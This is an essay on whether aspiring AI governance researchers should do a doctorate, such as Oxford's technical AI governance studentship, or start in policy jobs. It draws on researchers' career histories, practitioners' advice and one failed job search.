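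An applicant can get better evidence about a particular employer from its staff page. The most relevant staff are those hired in the past two or three years, at the level and in the field the applicant wants. It also helps to check whether they had their degrees before they joined. If a few recent hires don't have doctorates, the employer doesn't require one, but the page won't show how many other applicants without doctorates it turned down.

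## What people on each route report

People who have taken each route can describe what they learned in four years at Oxford or in a first policy job, which job notices and staff pages show little about. However, most of them have some reason to think well of the choice they made.

### The Oxford studentship

Each student on a technical AI governance (TAIG) studentship has two supervisors, one from Oxford's engineering or computer science department and one who works on governance, policy or law, according to *Why TAIG?* by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI). Students also get a computing budget. The suggested topics include compute governance (overseeing the chips and data centres that AI depends on), model evaluation, technical standards and information security. AIGI chose these topics in an exercise to find the most valuable problems in technical governance, and its staff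 help keep students' projects relevant to those problems.

The topics leave out much of AI governance. Someone who wants to study how treaties get ratified or how legislators think about AI probably belongs in a politics or law department.

AIGI expects graduates of its DPhil programme to be well placed for leadership roles in universities, AI companies, government and civil society. It says that AI companies, standards bodies and regulators have sought out recent graduates with similar profiles, but gives no figures. The programme probably has no graduates yet, because its main grant dates from 2025 and a DPhil takes at least three years.

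In *Technical governance*, 80,000 Hours reports that policy organisations have far more openings for people with technical skills than qualified people to fill them, which partly supports the claim about demand. But the skills it describes are reading a machine learning paper, understanding a hardware supply chain and assessing a report on a model's abilities. An engineer with a master's degree might already have all of these.

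Applicants apply directly to one of the two departments. According to AIGI's *How to Apply?*, the deadline to be considered for departmental funding for 2026 entry was 2 December 2025, though AIGI would consider applications until 3 March if it still had places. AIGI advises applicants to read *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* before drafting a proposal. Ben Bucknall, who co-wrote the paper, is now a DPhil student at Oxford.

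### Students with policy experience

Bucknall was until recently a research scholar at GovAI and a technical adviser at the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, according to *Benjamin Bucknall*, a profile by the research training programme MATS. He has master's degrees in mathematics and computational science, according to AIGI's profile *Ben Bucknall*.

Mauricio Baker worked as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team and later spent two years at RAND before starting his doctorate. He is still a fellow at RAND, according to AIGI's profile *Mauricio Baker*, and studies how countries could oversee AI hardware to cooperate on security risks. Michael Chen combines his DPhil with a policy job at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In that job he advises AI companies on their safety policies, according to AIGI's profile *Michael Chen*.

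At least three of the eight DPhil affiliates AIGI lists have held policy jobs, and two of those three still do. Some people with policy experience evidently think a doctorate is worth having. Their profiles don't include their reasons, which might include time for difficult technical work, a credential or an interest in the subject. A student with two years at RAND arrives knowing which questions officials ask, so someone who starts straight after a first degree may get less from the same programme.

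In an older University of Oxford interview, *Showing articles associated with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding spoke as a DPhil student in politics and international relations at the Future of Humanity Institute. He valued Oxford's strength in both technical AI research and governance, and thought researchers in the two fields needed to understand each other better. The interview is university publicity and the institute has since closed, but having both a technical and a governance supervisor is a sensible way to address the problem he described.

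### Which route produces senior researchers

Miles Brundage was combining a PhD with work himself when he suggested in 2017 that others might do so. The Future of Humanity Institute had offered him a fellowship just after he defended his dissertation proposal at Arizona State University, and he took it while remaining a PhD candidate, according to ASU News' *ASU student explores new frontiers of artificial intelligence, responsible innovation through collaboration* (2017).

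Brundage (2024) wrote in an April 2024 career advice essay that no formal credential would assure him that a candidate would add value. He was then managing a team at OpenAI and had also worked in academia and at the US Department of Energy. He treats a degree as a sign of persistence and of skill in a subject. He also gives a lot of weight to a candidate's writing, and he uses interviews to learn things a CV doesn't show, such as how someone works with others. His own team included people trained in fields including law, economics, philosophy and computer science.

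Brundage also had the impression that the field was short of senior researchers, meaning people who can run useful projects on their own and mentor others. Junior researchers who needed supervision were plentiful, with many applicants for each job. He thought the field was too young to have produced enough experienced people. He had no data for this, and the balance may have changed since.

If he was right, it matters which route is better at turning junior researchers into senior ones. A doctorate is good practice for working independently, because the student has to find a question, plan several years of work and finish it without a manager setting weekly tasks. In a first policy job, someone else usually chooses the questions.

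A senior policy researcher has to choose questions that a decision-maker needs answered, and answer them in time. Brundage finds many AI policy papers unhelpful because they come too early, when they are too abstract to guide anyone, or too late to affect the decision. A month's delay can make a paper less useful. People inside companies and governments can more easily foresee when a paper would be useful, while a doctoral student with no outside job will often miss that time.

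Christopher Parsons, who manages a team at Ontario's privacy regulator, made a similar distinction in April 2026. He thinks policy judgement comes with time and experience. The graduate courses he uses most were about how policy gets made, including how an issue gets onto a government's agenda. He also learned to lengthen or shorten a spoken briefing at short notice. A DPhil in engineering is unlikely to teach either. A blog he has run for almost 20 years helped him get hired, because employers often knew his work before they met him. Anyone can write a blog, but Parsons points out that graduate students have more time to read and write than they will in a job.

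The shortage of senior policy researchers is another reason to favour doctorates. Each junior researcher a think tank hires takes up some of a senior colleague's time. An engineering professor who supervises a thesis on secure chips probably isn't one of those senior policy researchers, so the doctorate adds supervision the field wouldn't otherwise have. This applies only partly to a TAIG studentship, because the second supervisor may well be a senior policy researcher.

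A couple of years of supervised policy work followed by a doctorate looks like the best preparation for the kind of researcher Brundage describes, and it is roughly what Baker is doing. This route takes five or six years in total. Someone who would rather advise officials or run a team than lead research probably gains more by staying in policy work, where they can start managing people sooner.

### Complaints about the PhD

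Some of the strongest criticism of the PhD comes from people in technical AI safety, who try to make AI systems behave as intended. A few of these critics quit PhDs themselves. Their experience is mostly in machine learning, so not all of it applies to governance.

One complaint about PhDs is slow feedback. A project can last a year or more, and the student learns whether it worked only when a journal or conference accepts it, or when nobody uses it. The problem is at least as bad in governance, where it's hard to tell whether any paper changed a policy. But it's also easier to fix there, since a policy argument doesn't need a long experiment. Brundage advises people to write short, informal pieces as well as formal papers, partly because the short pieces get comments sooner. A student who publishes a four-page brief from each thesis chapter would avoid much of the problem.

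Students may also get little supervision, with one meeting a week or less with a professor who has many other students and doesn't know the topic well. The risk may be greater for governance students because many policy schools have few people who understand AI. Having two supervisors from different fields should help, though AIGI doesn't specify how often they meet a student.

Critics add that universities lack the computing power and access to unreleased models that the most advanced research needs. This matters for researchers who test models but hardly affects those who study treaties. In governance, lack of information is the bigger problem. Brundage writes that academics and think tanks often know less about the technology than companies do, and less about which policies are feasible than governments do. However, academics can publish more freely than company staff and find it easier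 to appear impartial.

The claim from machine learning that employers don't care about degrees applies least well to governance. In machine learning, good code and papers can often take the place of a doctorate. Governance employers also look at people's work, but some are government agencies that tie pay to degrees. Even critics of the PhD accept that it can add credibility in policy.

The same critics concede that a PhD can make sense for someone who can't get a job in the field, because many doctoral programmes are easier to get into than the leading AI safety organisations. A PhD also provides several years of stable funding and, for some foreigners, a visa. The argument for a PhD as a fallback is weaker in the United States now that departments have cut places.

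### A view from policy schools

Potter, Allen and Taussig were taking doctorates at schools of international affairs when they wrote *Thinking About a Policy-Oriented PhD in International Relations?* (2017). But they concluded that the degree doesn't suit most people who want either pure scholarship or a career in policymaking.

They warn against a PhD as a fast track to senior government jobs. The most common advanced degree among top American foreign policy officials is in law, and officials with doctorates, such as Henry Kissinger, got there by less direct routes than people assume. PhD students work alone on projects of their own design, so they don't learn to manage a budget or get a decision through a bureaucracy. The cost is also higher than for a typical new graduate, because these programmes generally require a master's first, and someone who already has one may give up hundreds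 of thousands of dollars in pay.

Potter and colleagues do recommend the degree to people who want policy research jobs, for example at think tanks, or who want to specialize in a subject with few experts. AI governance had few in 2017, and parts of it still have few. They cite a survey of international relations professors in which 57% of those at policy schools took part in advocacy at least once a year, compared with 39% in political science departments. More than three quarters had also done consulting, compared with about half. The figures describe professors, so they support the claim that policy schools have useful contacts but don't show that their students get better jobs. Would-be academics are at a disadvantage in policy schools, since 63% of political science professors thought international relations PhDs belonged in departments like theirs.

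Potter and colleagues disagree with Brundage about dropping out. Brundage encourages people who are fairly serious about a PhD to apply, because they can leave later and will still have better skills and credentials than if they had never started. Potter and colleagues consider starting and not finishing the worst outcome, since it leaves someone with book knowledge and no degree. They are comparing dropping out with different alternatives. Brundage compares it with never starting a PhD, but leaves out what the person would have learned in a job instead. That comparison is fair for someone with no job offers, but Potter and colleagues are closer to the truth for someone turning down a good policy job.

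Leaving is also hard because students feel they have failed or let down their supervisor. One student in Germany dealt with this by planning, before starting the PhD, to review the choice later, and left when the review went badly. Other students could set a date for a review like this and ask someone outside the department to help with it.

### Careers with and without a doctorate

Individual careers can show that a route is possible but not how often it works, because people who tried it and failed rarely have profiles on an employer's website. Most of the people below also started when the field was small, and several joined new organisations, where it was easier to get a senior role young.

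Jade Leung helped found GovAI and ran its research and partnerships while still working on an Oxford doctorate about the geopolitics of AI, according to *Jade Leung*, an old Fundación Bankinter biography. She later led governance work at OpenAI. She was chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute when the prime minister appointed her as an adviser, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*. GovAI's profile *Jade Leung* lists her jobs but not her doctorate. Studying at Oxford probably put her in the right place to help start GovAI, but her work there may have helped her get the later jobs more than the degree did.

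Remco Zwetsloot moved between universities and policy jobs for years. Lawfare's biography *Remco Zwetsloot* describes him as a Yale doctoral student and a research fellow at Georgetown. According to CSIS (2021), the Washington think tank that was about to hire him, by October 2021 he had a master's degree from Yale, was completing his PhD at Oxford instead, and had spent three years on the founding team of CSET. He then co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service. His entry in The Org's business directory, *Remco Zwetsloot*, lists the Oxford doctorate among his qualifications.

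Helen Toner became CSET's director of strategy with a bachelor's degree in chemical engineering and a language diploma, according to ChinaFile's biography *Helen Toner*. She had previously advised on AI policy at Open Philanthropy and studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing. In June 2019 she testified before a US government commission on China, as did Jeffrey Ding, who was doing a doctorate. She completed a master's in security studies at Georgetown in 2021, according to Wikipedia's *Helen Toner*. CSET later appointed her interim executive director, according to its announcement *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*. CSET's profile *Helen Toner* now lists her as executive director and mentions no doctorate. Her career fits the Washington advice to work first and do a master's later, except that she already held a senior post when she finished the degree.

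Lennart Heim trained as a computer engineer, co-founded the research group Epoch and became a senior research fellow at GovAI. He worked at RAND from January 2024 to December 2025, according to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, and taught AI governance at its graduate school. GovAI's profile *Lennart Heim*, which still describes the RAND post as current, calls him a professor of policy analysis there. Neither page mentions a doctorate. A graduate school inside a think tank is an unusual employer, so his case doesn't show that a politics department would hire someone without a doctorate. Heim also had a public forecasting record, which anyone can check against what happened, so its value as evidence doesn't depend on a degree.

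Leung, Zwetsloot and Brundage all held research or policy jobs before they finished their doctorates, so none of them spent four years away from the field. Students who can do the same lose much less by doing a PhD, though these three may have managed it because they were unusually able.

A doctorate doesn't necessarily let someone skip the early steps into AI governance. Michael Bennett completed a philosophy PhD at York in 2017 and lectured at Nottingham Trent University until 2024. In 2025 he entered the field through two short fellowships, one of them at GovAI, even though his earlier research on democracy and corporate power is useful background.

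### A search that failed

People whose applications fail rarely write about it. One who did was a software developer in Canada with a first-class philosophy degree from Oxford. In 2023, worried about AI and tired of coding, they enrolled in a master's in international affairs because many Canadians in interesting policy jobs had taken it.

The degree went well. Scholarships paid for it, and the student wrote a thesis on AI policy, regularly sent research summaries to a senior official and completed a government internship. But nobody in the faculty knew much about AI, so the supervisor asked for an outside expert to help assess the thesis. After graduating, the student applied for every government job that seemed related to technology policy, including some advertised only internally, and to organisations connected with a major international report on AI safety. None offered an interview,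 and the student gave up about a year after the internship ended.

This student had done much of what career guides recommend, including a short degree, an internship and meetings with officials. Canada had few jobs in the field, and the student thought that expected spending cuts had made the shortage worse. A doctorate might have produced publications, but it would have postponed the job search for several years without creating more jobs in Canada.

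Officials and researchers had said the student sounded extremely well qualified. Their encouragement was poor evidence, because it was easy to give and none of them had to choose between candidates. A few applications during the first year of the degree would have been a better test. One employer's form asked for the most impactful area of AI governance the applicant had worked on, and the student had no good answer.
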